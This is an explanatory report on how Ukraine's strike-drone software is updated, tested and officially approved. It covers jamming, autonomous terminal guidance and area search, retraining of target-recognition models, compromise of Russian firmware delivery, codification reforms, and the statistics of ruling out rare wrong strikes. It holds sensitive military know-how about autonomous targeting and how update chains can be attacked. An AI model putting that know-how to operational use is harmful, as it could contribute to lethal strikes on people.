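A jammer has its greatest advantage near the target. Hopping at random between channels helps only while some stay clear. With 16 channels, a jammer that covers one hits about 6 per cent of transmissions, one that covers four hits 25 per cent, and one that covers all 16 hits every transmission. A jammer that spreads its power over more channels is weaker on each, but one mounted on the target usually has power to spare. Transmitting quietly, as Sagduyu's radio learned to do, helps only against a jammer that switches on only when it detects a signal, and one protecting a single truck can stay on continuously.

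Computing power may be a smaller obstacle. Haigh says developers can shrink models to fit the hardware they have, even very small chips. Even a perfect radio link would remove only one of the reasons for autonomy.

A better radio could still make it easier to supervise a drone that has locked onto its target. If a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour loses its link 1,000 metres from the target, nobody can call off the attack for the last 36 seconds. If the link holds until 300 metres, that falls to 11 seconds.

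## How does a software update reach a drone in the field?

When a countermeasure defeats a drone, people have to change its software and install the new version on drones that may already be in a dugout near the front. The Fourth Law, for example, refined its neural networks so that its guidance would stay locked on Russian vehicles driving through shadow, according to Kyiv Independent. A truck that turns dark under a row of trees may no longer look like the object the pilot marked. To fix that, a company needs to collect video of such cases, mark where the truck was, retrain and check the model, and get the update to the units that fly its drones.

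### Three kinds of change

An update can change a drone in three very different ways.

| Kind of change | What engineers alter | Example | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight and radio settings | How the drone flies and which radio channels it uses | Firmware that let Mavic pilots change frequency | Stability, range, other crews' links |
| Retrained recognition model | The values inside the model, while the program around it stays the same | Holding a lock on a truck in shadow | Recognition of objects that the old model got right |
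| New function | What the drone can do without its pilot | Terminal guidance, swarming or area search on a drone that lacked it | Any connected function, and possibly who chooses the target |

The size of a code change is a poor guide to its importance. Changing a drone's lost-link rule from "abort" to "search" may mean editing a single value, but the update belongs in the last row because the drone can then pick its own target.

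Retraining a recognition model may shift millions of values at once, so engineers can't usefully compare two versions line by line as they can with ordinary code. They learn what changed only by running the model on test images.

Errors in a retrained model matter most when no pilot checks what it detects. An August 2026 release from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, lists two of the most common uses for models trained on the ministry's data. One is terminal guidance. In the other, the drone enters a set area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The ministry doesn't say whether that logic includes attacking without approval, but it has said elsewhere that a human makes the final decision.

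### From footage to labelled frames

Ukraine has far more video than it can use. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports that more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones in the air collect many terabytes of footage daily. The footage varies in quality and often sits in separate databases. Before a model can learn from it, someone has to mark and name the objects in each chosen frame. The Ukrainian drone developer Walrus says that labelling data, cleaning it and training take the most time and money. In his experience, good labels matter far more than a good model.

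Avengers Labs, a platform for training military AI, has the largest store of labelled images that the ministry describes. The team behind DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battle-management system, built it on 5 million labelled frames, most of them from DELTA. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets, and the team keeps adding more. A detection system trained on this collection now processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month.

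Five million frames is only about 56 hours of video at 25 frames a second, which 9,000 drones filming at once would record in 22 seconds. Labellers have good reason to skip most frames, since neighbouring ones are nearly identical, but labelling still limits the supply of training data much more than filming does.

Jamming also affects which failures end up in the archive. When a jammer cuts an FPV drone's link, the video stops just as the software starts flying the drone on its own, so the footage most useful for improving terminal guidance is the hardest to collect, unless a second drone films the attack.

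Bad labels can teach a drone to attack the wrong targets. If labellers mark burnt-out tanks as tanks, the drone may learn to attack wrecks, and if they mark every pickup near a trench as military, it may learn to attack pickups. More footage labelled the same way would reinforce the mistake.

A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, focuses on intercepting aerial targets. More than 100 Ukrainian companies use it, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. It holds visual and thermal images taken in different weather and at different times of day, which matters because a model that tracks a drone well in daylight may fail on a thermal image at night.

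### Who may train on the data

Companies join Avengers Labs under Cabinet Resolution No. 310, adopted on 12 March 2026. *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* (2026), a briefing by the Ukrainian law firm Asters, describes the rules. A company sends the ministry a proposal with evidence that it meets the criteria, is free of sanctions and has no links with Russia. The ministry reviews the proposal within 30 days. The two sides then sign an agreement covering the term and territory of use, confidentiality, subcontractors and liability. Ukrainian firms pay nothing for the licence, and the first had signed by August.

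Developers may use the platform to train, configure and test models, but they may not extract or copy the images. According to Walrus, one reason for such caution is that frames can reveal where units operate and how they choose targets. But the ban probably makes faults harder to trace, because a company whose model fails on certain images can't take them back to its own office to study.

Foreign partners work under similar limits. Britain became the first to gain access on 24 August 2026, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British defence companies may train models there without the data leaving Ukraine's protected system. One of the first joint projects looks at low-power AI chips for future drones, which could ease the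 shortage of onboard computing power.

### Checking the new version

A developer can test a new model on stored video or in flight on a drone. WhoWhatWhy, an American news site, photographed The Fourth Law's team trying out different attack scenarios to improve its system. Such flights can show whether the drone still steers properly, but a small company can make only a limited number. Stored video covers many more situations at little cost. The test frames need to come from flights that weren't used in training, because otherwise the model can score well on pictures it has practically memorised.

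Even on a fair test, a model's average score can rise while it gets worse at finding one type of target. Suppose a test contains 500 images of tanks, 400 of trucks and 100 of artillery pieces, and the old model finds 70 per cent of each. After developers retrain it on recent footage of tanks, it finds 425 tanks, the same 280 trucks and only 40 artillery pieces. Its overall score rises from 70 to 74.5 per cent, but it now misses six artillery pieces in ten. Engineers call this a regression, and they catch it by comparing the two versions on each type of target separately. They also need pictures of buses, tractors and empty roads to check for new false alarms.

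A settings change needs a narrower check, mainly of flight and radio. A new function needs the broadest check because it can interact with everything else on the drone. A company that adds area search, for instance, has to find out what happens when the drone loses its satellite signal mid-search.

### One stack for many airframes

Much of this software comes from companies that sell a module, usually a small computer with software, that other manufacturers fit to their own drones. Units can also choose from 46 AI products, including guidance modules and target recognition, on Brave1 Market, the government's online marketplace for defence technology.

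One of the largest examples is Auterion's Skynode S, which adds terminal guidance to the Shrike, an FPV drone that pilots used to fly by hand all the way. This new function needs new hardware as well as code. In July 2026, Auterion and the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall began delivering 50,000 Shrikes fitted with Skynode S, and the German government is paying for them (Rozouvan, 2026, *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*).

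The same operating system, AuterionOS, will run on two winged drone models based on designs by the Ukrainian company Airlogix. *Auterion Airlogix JV's UAVs for Ukraine to include swarming capability* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports plans for thousands of these drones, all able to use Auterion's swarm software, Nemyx. A drone that already carries the necessary computer and radios could gain the ability to swarm through software alone.

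With a shared software stack, engineers can write a fix once and use it on several kinds of drone, though they still have to test it on each because a winged aircraft can't stop and turn on the spot like a quadcopter. But an update that makes the target lock slip from trucks to their shadows may also do so on every model that uses the software, and a Russian decoy that fools one model may fool the others.

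### Delivery, and attacks on delivery

The best-documented delivery system is Russian. In July 2023 a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front released "1001", modified firmware for the Chinese-made Mavic 3. It removed the manufacturer's limits on height, distance and flight zones, and let the drone fly without satellite navigation to avoid spoofing. In the terms used above, it was mostly a change of settings.

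Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* describes how drone firmware reached Russian troops. The developers put each new version on a remote server. Special laptops, called terminals, apparently downloaded it, and staff at service centres used them to install it on drones that soldiers brought in. By August 2024 there were more than 400 of these centres, some close to the front. The developers kept the firmware off the public internet so that civilians and Ukrainians couldn't get it, although there are occasional reports of leaks.

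In July 2025 someone broke into the servers, put a false message on the terminals and shut the system down. The developers told service centres to disconnect their terminals. They said the firmware was intact and called the risk of malicious code "extremely low", according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. Shakirov estimates that the shutdown could have stopped 500 to 560 installations a day, based on the developers' own totals, which outsiders can't verify. The intruder could have done more harm by quietly altering the firmware, because the service centres would have installed the altered version themselves.

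Developers usually guard against malicious updates with a digital signature, a code that only they can produce and that the drone checks before it accepts new software. This does not help if an intruder changes the software before the developers sign it.

Updates carried on memory sticks don't depend on a server, but the sticks can spread malware. In May 2026, the German drone maker STARK and IBM's German branch presented a system meant to remove that risk. According to UNN's *German drones for Ukraine to receive "express updates" directly on the battlefield* (2026), which relays trade-press reports, the system sends updates to each drone through the network of the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. An update becomes available only once it is on German military servers, so the armed forces can hold back a version, an option that soldiers using "1001" did not have.

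Ukraine already flies STARK's Virtus drone but may not be able to use the full system, which depends on German servers. In Germany, the system could serve several thousand Virtus drones that STARK (2026) has contracted to deliver. According to hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition Systeme mittlerer Reichweite* (2026), the Bundeswehr had almost finished formally verifying Virtus and a rival drone, Helsing's HX-2, by 2 October. Any later update would change the verified software, and each country's rules determine whether that requires new approval or a fresh legal review.

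### Old and new versions side by side

A strike drone flies once, so many never receive an update. A unit that keeps 300 drones and uses 20 a day has 15 days of stock. If the maker puts a new version only on newly built drones and crews use the oldest drones first, the unit will fly the old version for about two more weeks. If another version arrives in that time, the unit will have three versions in stock.

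Mixed software versions are mainly a nuisance when they differ in a radio setting, since a pilot may find a channel missing, but they are dangerous when they differ in the lost-link rule or the target list. For example, one drone may abort if its target disappears behind a house, while another of the same type flies on to the last known position. A pilot who confuses the two may attack near civilians, believing the drone will abort. Crews therefore need to see the version before takeoff, and someone needs to record each drone's version.

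The STARK and IBM system makes that record more important, because operators could install different software for each mission just before launch. It can also update drones that have been in storage, though old ones may also need new hardware. Sellers have a commercial interest in such updates. A paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Innovationsfreundliche Beschaffung und “aktive” Lagerhaltung von Loitering Munition für die Bundeswehr*, proposes that the Bundeswehr buy drones with automated updates included.

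### What comes back, and how fast

The process starts again when crews report what happened. A drone that explodes usually destroys its records, so developers rely on whatever video got through and on the pilot's account. A developer who mistakes a dirty lens or a jammer for a software fault will retrain a model that was working. According to Asters, Ukraine's rules for combat trials of new products let the report include log files, video and radio intercepts, which should make such errors rarer.

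Public accounts rarely give times for the separate stages of an update. The 30-day limit in Resolution No. 310 applies to a company's admission to the platform, and nobody has published how long labelling, retraining or checking usually takes. The estimates of weekly or monthly change that soldiers and officials gave Molloy and others mix software with hardware and tactics. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* reports that Maria Berlinska, who heads the Ukrainian project Victory Drones, says the technology at the front can change within several months, but she too is describing the whole contest rather than software alone.

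Reports of shorter update intervals come largely from people who make or sell the software. Army Recognition's account of Germany's purchase presents a "much shorter cycle" of updates as central to the manufacturers' offer but doesn't give its length. The promise of new software just before launch is for a product that STARK and IBM had only just unveiled.

Only the "1001" developers give a version count. They had reached version 53 about two years after the first release, or roughly one version every two weeks if they skipped no numbers. Installation is very unlikely to have kept up. The developers claimed that 250,000 drones had been modified by the end of May 2025. If only a tenth of those were still flying, installing every new version on each of them would have taken about 1,800 installations a day, more than three times the rate at which the service centres were modifying new drones.

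## How did Ukraine shorten official approval of drones and military software?

Ukraine shortened approval mainly by cutting paperwork. The Ministry of Defence reduced its review of a new drone from 20 days to 10, and in 2026 the government dropped several checks and made manufacturers responsible for the accuracy of their own figures. Units can also buy unapproved drones and software. Ukraine has published no rule on when a software update or a new AI function needs new approval.

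### What codification certifies

Codification gives a product a NATO stock number, the code that identifies it in the supply system, and clears it for use by the armed forces. According to UNN's *Rocket systems, howitzers, mortars*, the state budget can then pay for it.

The manufacturer does most of the work before officials see anything. Under the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Codification of military equipment samples*, a guide for manufacturers, the company builds the product, writes a test programme, carries out the tests and reports the results. It then submits five documents:

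1. A letter with the product's name, purpose and performance figures.
2. The test programme and methods.
3. The test report, with a protocol confirming each declared figure.
4. Draft technical specifications, which set out what the product must do and how to check it.
5. Proof that a full set of working design documents exists.

The ministry registers the package and checks that it is complete. A military representative, who deals with manufacturers for the ministry, reviews the design documents. A commission then compares the test results with the declared figures and, if they match, recommends the product for codification.

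The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Only five documents* lists incomplete packages and untested figures among manufacturers' most common mistakes. Manufacturers have to correct these mistakes, which takes the process past the ten days.

But the manufacturer chooses which figures to declare. If a drone doesn't reach its declared range, the company may improve the drone or lower the declared range, provided the drone still meets the General Staff's minimum requirements. A company could also declare and prove its software's detection rate without measuring false alarms.

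Codification therefore certifies that a sample performed as its manufacturer declared and met the minimum requirements. It covers whether the drone works under heavy jamming or can tell a truck from a bus only if the declared figures or the minimum requirements include those points. Outsiders often can't check whether they do, because some of the requirements are secret. None of the five documents is a legal assessment of the weapon.

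### From 20 days to ten

Before 2023, Ukrainian law didn't define how the state should buy drones, according to *Порівняльний аналіз порядку закупівлі безпілотних систем* (2026) by the Ukrainian NGO StateWatch. Resolution No. 256 of March 2023 started a two-year experiment in buying Ukrainian-made drones and electronic warfare equipment, which allowed private companies to expand production to hundreds of thousands of drones a year. The government then changed the approval rules several times.

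| Date | Measure | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2023 | Amendment to Resolution No. 345, the 2015 rules for supplying defence goods | 20 days to clear a new model |
| 28 May 2024 | Ministry instruction on supplying weapons | 10 days; no duplicate reviews |
| 20 December 2024 | Resolution No. 1450 | Updated procedure for Ukrainian-made tactical drones and EW |
| 2 March 2026 | Amendments to several resolutions | No proof of urgent need; manufacturers approve their own specifications; their quality certificate is enough for tactical drones and EW |
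| 10 April 2026 | Resolution No. 489 | The ministry may buy uncodified products for combat trials |
| 25 November 2026 | Cabinet decision | No notice of need from the General Staff for drones; no repeat checks for EW that has passed joint tests |

The ten days begin only when a complete package arrives, so they do not include testing, which can take longer than the review for an autonomous drone. Mezha's *Ukrainian developer of AI solutions for FPV drones codified its products* quotes Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law as saying in September 2025 that approval of his company's products had required long preparation, more than a week of tests at a range and a lot of paperwork. A company without its own test site can ask to use a military range, which may add to the delay. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence runs a service, Iron Polygon, to speed up such requests.

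Much of the time saved before 2026 came from removing duplicate reviews. Neither that nor the first change in March 2026 by itself means less testing. Until that change, the ministry evaluated a product only if the state procurement body had confirmed a need for it. A company with a new idea could get stuck because the procurement body had not yet seen the product and so had not asked for it. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification* describes the reform as separating technical evaluation from procurement planning.

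Two other changes in March gave manufacturers more control. They now approve their own technical specifications and register them without the state customer's consent. A manufacturer's quality certificate is also enough for the state to buy tactical drones and EW equipment. Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the state can buy these systems without its standard quality-assurance procedures, and that the contractor takes full responsibility for their declared performance, safety and technical condition.

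The quality certificate is a bigger concession than ending the proof-of-need requirement. Codification examines a sample, while quality assurance covers the drones the state buys. A company can pass codification with a carefully built sample and later switch to a cheaper camera or make a bad batch. The state now largely leaves it to the company to catch such problems.

### What the November decision adds

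Prime Minister Serhii Koretskyi announced the latest changes on 25 November 2026, saying that drone manufacturers no longer have to wait for the military to establish a need for their model before they start codification (Ukrinform, *Кабмін спростив кодифікацію нових зразків дронів, РЕБ та вибухових речовин*, 2026).

For drones, much of this change repeats the March reform, but it also removes a specific notice. According to *Уряд спростив кодифікацію українських БпЛА і РЕБ* (2026), in the computer magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, the ministry can now codify a drone based on the manufacturer's documents, without a notice from the General Staff or the relevant command confirming a need for that model. The March reform had ended the general requirement to prove an urgent need, so the notice was probably left over in the special procedure for drones.

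The decision also gives the ministry ten working days to codify a drone after receiving the documents. Ten working days is normally two calendar weeks, so this is no faster than the ten days promised in 2024 and may be slower. The new limit probably helps companies by making the deadline firmer.

The changes for EW equipment go further. If joint tests with the military have confirmed a jammer's declared characteristics, the ministry must codify it within ten days, based on the test report and a fixed set of documents. Officials may not recheck it against ministry and General Staff requirements or ask for more documents. A manufacturer that skips the joint tests can email its own factory test reports instead. Its jammer must still meet the official requirements, and the company is responsible for the accuracy of the data.

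According to Korrespondent.net's *Кабмин ускорил кодификацию оборонной продукции* (2026), the ministry stressed that codification would still involve checking a product's characteristics and test results. The November decision is consistent with this, because it removes a second review of joint tests but keeps the tests. On the factory-test route, however, the commission may have only the manufacturer's account of how the tests went.

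Faster approval of jammers shortens only one part of Ukraine's response when Russian drones move to a new frequency band, as they did in July 2024.

### Buying before approval

Units can use products that the ministry hasn't codified through two routes. One is Brave1 Market, which offers both codified and uncodified products. The government's defence technology cluster, Brave1 (2025), launched it with more than 1,000 products, including drones, AI technologies and software. Soldiers choose a product from the catalogue and arrange the purchase with the manufacturer, and their unit pays from its own funds. Brave1 also planned to add reviews by soldiers.

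Under the other route, Resolution No. 489, the ministry does the buying. According to Asters, the ministry collects problems that the armed forces report and looks for products that might solve them. It weighs each product's characteristics, likely tactics and earlier test results, then decides how many to buy and which units should get them. The units use the product in combat and report on whether it performs as declared, whether it solves the problem and whether the forces should adopt it. If the report is good, the ministry can codify the product where necessary and buy more.

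Codification normally comes before combat, and under this procedure combat comes first. Reports from units under Russian jamming can give the commission information that a manufacturer's test range may not provide. The ministry also says it previously had no procedure for buying new products specifically for testing, so they reached units haphazardly. But the first users are testing a weapon where its errors can kill people, without even the limited assurance of codification.

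Resolution No. 489 covers upgraded models and components as well as new weapons. An existing drone with a new search function seems to qualify, so the ministry could buy a batch and send it to a unit before anyone decides whether the drone must be codified again.

### Is software approved alone or with the drone?

Autonomy software can be codified as a separate module or as part of a complete drone, at least when it comes with hardware. The Fourth Law codified both its TFL-1 autonomy module and a 10-inch FPV drone that carries it. The module can now have its own place in the supply system, and the army can also buy the complete drone.

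The ministry's guide for manufacturers illustrates the same choice with an antenna. The antenna's manufacturer can codify it as a separate item, or the drone's manufacturer can add it to the drone's technical specifications and test the combination. The second route requires a separate amendment for each type of drone that carries the antenna. An AI module would presumably follow the same pattern, but the guide doesn't mention one. It also doesn't cover software without hardware, such as a recognition model that a company sends to units over a network.

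Azhnyuk said approval was much stricter for autonomous products than for ordinary or fibre-optic FPV drones. His company had also needed a certificate of joint tests from Ukraine's National Defence University. The certificate suggests that officials treated AI modules as a special case in 2025, though as a seller Azhnyuk has reason to stress how hard his product was to approve. It isn't public what extra tests officials required, or whether those requirements survived the 2026 reforms.

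Once the ministry has codified a product, its guide treats later changes according to how much they alter it:

| Change to a codified product | What the manufacturer must do | NATO stock number |
|---|---|---|
| A correction that doesn't affect performance or operating conditions | Send a notice of change | Same |
| Longer range or a better camera | Run new tests and send a notice of change with the report | Usually the same |
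| A different frame, more engines or a new purpose | Codify it as a new product | New |
| Worse performance | Codify it as a new product | New |

For the tests in the second row, the manufacturer appoints the commission that runs them and agrees on the programme with the military representative, who selects the samples and takes part. Officials decide case by case whether a change is large enough to need a new number.

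These rules suit physical changes better than software changes. For example, changing a drone's lost-link rule from "abort" to "search" leaves its frame, engines, range and camera the same, and perhaps its declared figures too. Officials could reasonably say that the drone has a new purpose or that its purpose is still to destroy vehicles, but they will consider the question only if the company reports the change.

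Retraining a recognition model can raise its overall score while making it worse at finding one type of target. If the drone's specifications list only the overall score, the change counts as an improvement and the drone keeps its number. If they list a score for each type of target, the company may have to codify the drone again because one score has fallen.

Crews also can't tell from the number which software a drone carries. A manufacturer can keep the same number for an improved drone only if it stops producing the old version, but units may still have older drones with that number in storage.

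Requiring new tests for every update would create a lot of work. In the first eight months of 2026, the ministry codified 565 Ukrainian-made drone systems. If each system received one update a month, officials would have to process about 130 notices a week for those systems alone, each with a test report. A workable rule would have to separate updates that change what a drone may attack from those that only retune a radio, and the ministry has not published such a rule.

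Information-security checks are just as unclear. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *MoD adopts new cybersecurity standards for information systems* announces minimum requirements for systems that the ministry and the armed forces use, but it isn't clear whether a drone's onboard computer counts as one. CEE Legal Matters' *Prohibited Software* describes a separate procedure from October 2025, under which the state's communications-security service keeps a public list of banned software and network equipment. The list could keep a program known to be unsafe off a drone, but it doesn't require anyone to examine new programs. The five codification documents don't include a security assessment either.

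Resolution No. 310 covers only access to the ministry's training data, and training a model on that data doesn't make the model officially approved.

### More models, and who answers for them

Ukraine needed faster approval because the state could not legally buy products before they were approved, and the number of manufacturers had grown sharply. When the full-scale invasion began, Ukraine had seven drone manufacturers and two electronic warfare companies, according to Fedorov, who was defence minister by March 2026. By then it had more than 500 drone manufacturers and more than 200 electronic warfare companies. Even a sole trader can apply for codification. Few of these companies could survive a long wait for approval without sales to the state.

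The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Deep strike, middle strike, electronic warfare* (2026) reports 1,526 models of weapons and equipment codified in the first eight months of 2026, up 55 per cent from 983 in the same months of 2025. Nearly 91 per cent were Ukrainian-made, up from 86 per cent. Those shares imply roughly 140 foreign models in each period, so almost all the growth came from Ukrainian manufacturers.

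The ten-day limit applied in both years, so it can't explain this rise. The March reform may explain some of it, and the growing number of companies probably explains more. The total also includes modernised models and goods such as vehicles and optical equipment. It doesn't measure how many drones reached the front or how well they worked.

Lieutenant General Ivan Havryliuk, then first deputy defence minister, said that only some of the many available models of unmanned systems were effective enough, according to Odessa Journal's *Ivan Havryliuk*. He was presenting a study of corruption risks in buying drones and electronic warfare equipment. Good and mediocre models can both meet their declared figures and pass codification, so someone still has to choose among them, which creates a risk of corruption.

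A study by Ukraine's National Agency on Corruption Prevention (NACP) found that the state had no unified approach to introducing innovative drones and electronic warfare equipment. It recommended a clear procedure for testing and buying them competitively. NACP's *Anti-corruption expertise in the defence sector* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the agency objected to draft drone procurement rules that didn't regulate how the parties could change a contract's essential terms.

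The agency also found that the draft of Resolution No. 489 didn't define the grounds on which officials would decide to buy a product, or what the decision had to contain, according to NACP's *The Ministry of Defense has developed a mechanism* (2026). An official could have sent a favoured company's drone to the front as an "innovation" without explaining why. The ministry corrected this, and the agency now supports the procedure. The final version also limits the contractor's profit to 25 per cent of production cost and requires an independent estimate of the product's value.

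The NACP thus supports a faster route if officials have to justify what they buy. Under a March 2026 order, the ministry bases its drone requirements on battlefield data and proven effectiveness, a change that NACP (2026) credits to its own recommendations. Dropping the requirement to prove need could also reduce corruption, because an official who controls that proof can hold up one company's product while approving a competitor's. But battlefield data favours products that units already use, so a new company first needs a trial or a direct sale to a unit.

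Manufacturer liability is a weaker safeguard than state inspection. Ukraine's anti-corruption programme, published by the NACP, identifies control during production as a problem because it can't completely prevent defective weapons from being supplied. The March rules take the opposite approach to this problem by reducing the state's role and making the manufacturer fully responsible for quality. Supporters of the rules can fairly argue that state inspection wasn't catching every fault either, and that inspectors would struggle to keep up with 500 companies.

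Holding manufacturers responsible deters bad work only if the buyer can prove a fault. A dead battery or a warhead that fails on the ground leaves evidence. When a drone veers away from a truck, the cause may be faulty software or a pilot who locked on to the wrong object, and the explosion usually destroys the records that would show which.

Proof is even harder when one company builds the drone and another supplies its guidance. The manufacturer certifies the whole product, so it may be responsible for software that it didn't write and that the supplier can change after delivery. In its announcement of the March rules, the ministry doesn't say how the two companies should share that responsibility.

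## What is lost when combat software is tested less?

When armies test software less, they mainly lose the ability to know how often it makes rare, harmful mistakes. A few dozen flights can show whether a drone usually hits its target, but it takes hundreds or thousands to show that it seldom hits anything else. Many software versions go out of date before anyone could fly that many. However, each week of testing also delays an improvement that crews may badly need.

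### The case for skipping a month of tests

Suppose an update will work for 12 weeks before the other side has a countermeasure, and testing takes four of those weeks, leaving eight weeks of use. If crews fly the same number of missions each week, total hits are proportional to 12*p* for the untested version and 8*q* for the tested one, where *p* and *q* are their success rates. Testing produces more hits only if *q* is more than 1.5 times *p*.

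A drone that hits 40 per cent of the time untested would have to hit more than 60 per cent of the time after testing. One that already hits 70 per cent of the time would have to exceed 105 per cent, so a month of testing could never pay for itself in hits. The balance depends on how long the update lasts and how long the tests take:

| Weeks until the countermeasure | Weeks of testing | Weeks of use left | Success rate must rise by more than |
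|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 200% |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 26 | 4 | 22 | 18% |
| 12 | 1 | 11 | 9% |

The calculation overstates the hits lost to testing in one respect, because crews keep flying the old version in the meantime. If the old version hits 20 per cent of the time and the untested new one 40, the tested one produces more hits overall if its hit rate is above 50 per cent, rather than 60.

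It also assumes that the 12 weeks start when the update is ready. That is right if the enemy is about to change its jammers anyway. If the enemy starts work on a countermeasure only after meeting the new drone, testing delays the start of the 12 weeks but doesn't shorten them. Even a small improvement from testing then justifies the delay, unless troops at the front can't wait a month.

Even so, there is a strong case for releasing an update quickly when it only restores a lost radio link, because crews who can't fly without it gain little from waiting a month for slightly more reliable firmware.

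### Harm and trust

The calculation counts only hits on intended targets, so it treats a drone that crashes in an empty field the same as one that strikes a bus. Suppose crews make 50 guided strikes a week and a fault sends one in 100 to the wrong object. Over 12 weeks, that is six wrong strikes out of 600. If crews spend the first four weeks testing, and this removes the fault without changing the overall success rate, they avoid those six strikes but give up a third of their hits.

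Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the six drones would have struck, because hitting six occupied houses would be far worse than wrecking six trucks. The commander who gains the extra hits also rarely suffers from the errors. For a drone that searches for its own targets, errors could be far more common than one in 100, as the earlier example of a road full of civilian vehicles showed.

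Faults also endanger an army's own troops. Infantry may be relying on a strike that never comes, and a warhead that doesn't explode leaves a live charge on ground they may have to cross.

Lost trust can cancel out the time gained by testing less. If crews use an untested update on only two-thirds of the missions for which they would use a tested one, its 12 weeks of use are worth only eight, the same as if testing had delayed it by a month. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, call this paradox "the speed of trust". Both men, who have run the Pentagon's operational test office, argue that commanders hesitate to rely on systems whose limits they don't know. They add that without good tests, users may also trust AI too much.

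An American experiment shows how trust in combat software can fail. DARPA built an air combat program that easily beat a human pilot in simulation. Its engineers then put the program in a real aircraft with a test pilot who could switch it off. According to Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the novel manoeuvres that had excited people in simulation led the pilots to shut it down. More hours in the same simulator would presumably not have revealed the problem. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports Wallin's conclusion that developers should involve operators much earlier.

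### Why rare errors are hard to rule out

If a drone attacks the wrong object with probability *e* on each flight, its chance of making *n* independent flights without such an error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below *e*, testers need enough flights, all error-free, that this chance is at most 5 per cent. That requires (1 − *e*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *e*).

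Dividing three by the error rate gives roughly the number of test flights needed. The table lists the exact numbers, the time they take at 20 flights a day, and their cost at Jajcay's estimate of $500 per sortie.

| Error rate to rule out | Flights needed with no errors | Time at 20 flights a day | Cost at $500 a flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1.5 days | $14,500 |
| 1% | 299 | 15 days | about $150,000 |
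| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 days | about $1.5 million |

If one error occurs during the tests, the number of flights needed to show an error rate below 1 per cent rises from 299 to 473. A four-week test at 20 flights a day produces 560 flights. If none has an error, the test can only show that the error rate is below about 0.5 per cent. Ruling out an error rate of one in 1,000 would take 21 weeks at that pace, longer than the 12-week life of the update.

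Small error rates matter when armies launch thousands of drones. Among the 10,000 Hornets that Ukraine reportedly launched in three months, an error rate of 0.1 per cent would mean ten wrong strikes, and 1 per cent would mean 100. Software could therefore complete 299 test flights without an error and still cause nearly 100 wrong strikes in one season.

The Fourth Law's module hit its target in all of its first ten test launches, which rules out a failure rate above 26 per cent, but only under test conditions. Its weaker start in combat could be partly due to chance, but Russian jamming, moving targets and less experienced crews are more likely reasons.

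The formula holds only if the test flights resemble the flights the drone will make in use. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that testers learn little about other conditions by repeating the same ones. It lists weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy action and friendly forces among the things that can vary, and puts the number of possible combinations in the billions to trillions. Even three kinds of weather, day and night, and four types of target make 24 combinations. Showing an error rate below 1 per cent in each would take 7,176 flights without an error.

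Testers can reduce that number by varying several conditions at once and analysing the results together. This works only if performance in untried combinations resembles performance in the tested ones, which engineers can rarely be sure of with a recognition model.

Recorded video and simulation are the only practical way to run 2,995 trials of recognition software, but they are less realistic than live tests. Schmidt and Guertin (2026), writing with the software engineer John Robert in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, warn that a simulator nobody has checked against reality gives false confidence. The US military abandoned its first design for the F-35 fighter's combat simulator. The second version succeeded, but only after manufacturers had built more than 1,000 of the aircraft, so faults it exposed cost more to fix.

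### How much evidence survives an update

The 299 clean flights tested the old model, so strictly speaking the retrained one has no test flights. But when a new version shares most of its parts with the old one, the old results should count for something. If testers counted each old flight as half a new one, the 299 would count as about 150, and they would need another 150. Nobody knows the right discount, which might be close to zero for a new radio setting and nearly total for a retrained recognition model.

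Replaying old flights helps narrow this down. Engineers can run both versions on the video from the 299 flights and examine every case where their outputs differ. But if the new version would have turned left where the old one turned right, the recording doesn't show what the camera would have seen after the left turn.

Frequent updates can replace each software version before enough evidence about it has accumulated. A unit that flies 20 missions a day makes 280 flights in two weeks. If a new version arrives every two weeks, no version reaches 299 flights in that unit. Combining reports from several units would solve this if the units use the same version and count errors in the same way.

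Under US policy, the testing an update needs depends on what it changes. After any change, Directive 3000.09 requires testers to check that critical safety features still work. A new or revised "operating state", such as following a target, searching or aborting, needs its own tests. A change to the rules for moving between states, such as making a drone search instead of abort when it loses its communications link, may require new operational tests of the whole system.

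Software design can also reduce the number of test flights needed. The Department of Defense recommends "code isolation", which keeps critical software such as flight control separate from the rest. A fault in one part then can't spread to another, so minor changes need less testing. This approach costs more at the start, and it does little to reduce testing for updates to the target-recognition model, which is itself critical software.

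### What goes wrong in use

Jajcay's statistics remain among the most detailed failure counts from a single FPV team, though they describe hand-flown drones in 2024 and 2025, before AI guidance spread. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that prevented take-off, usually in the radio receiver or the video transmitter. Crews tended to find the fault while preparing to launch. They fixed some of the drones with a software update in the field, and often used the others for spare parts.

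Of every 100 drones delivered, perhaps 75 could fly, which gives about 32 hits at the team's success rate of 43 per cent. A manufacturer could have caught many of the faults by switching the drone on and checking the video before shipping it. This takes minutes, so testing for the most common fault in his account would hardly slow delivery.

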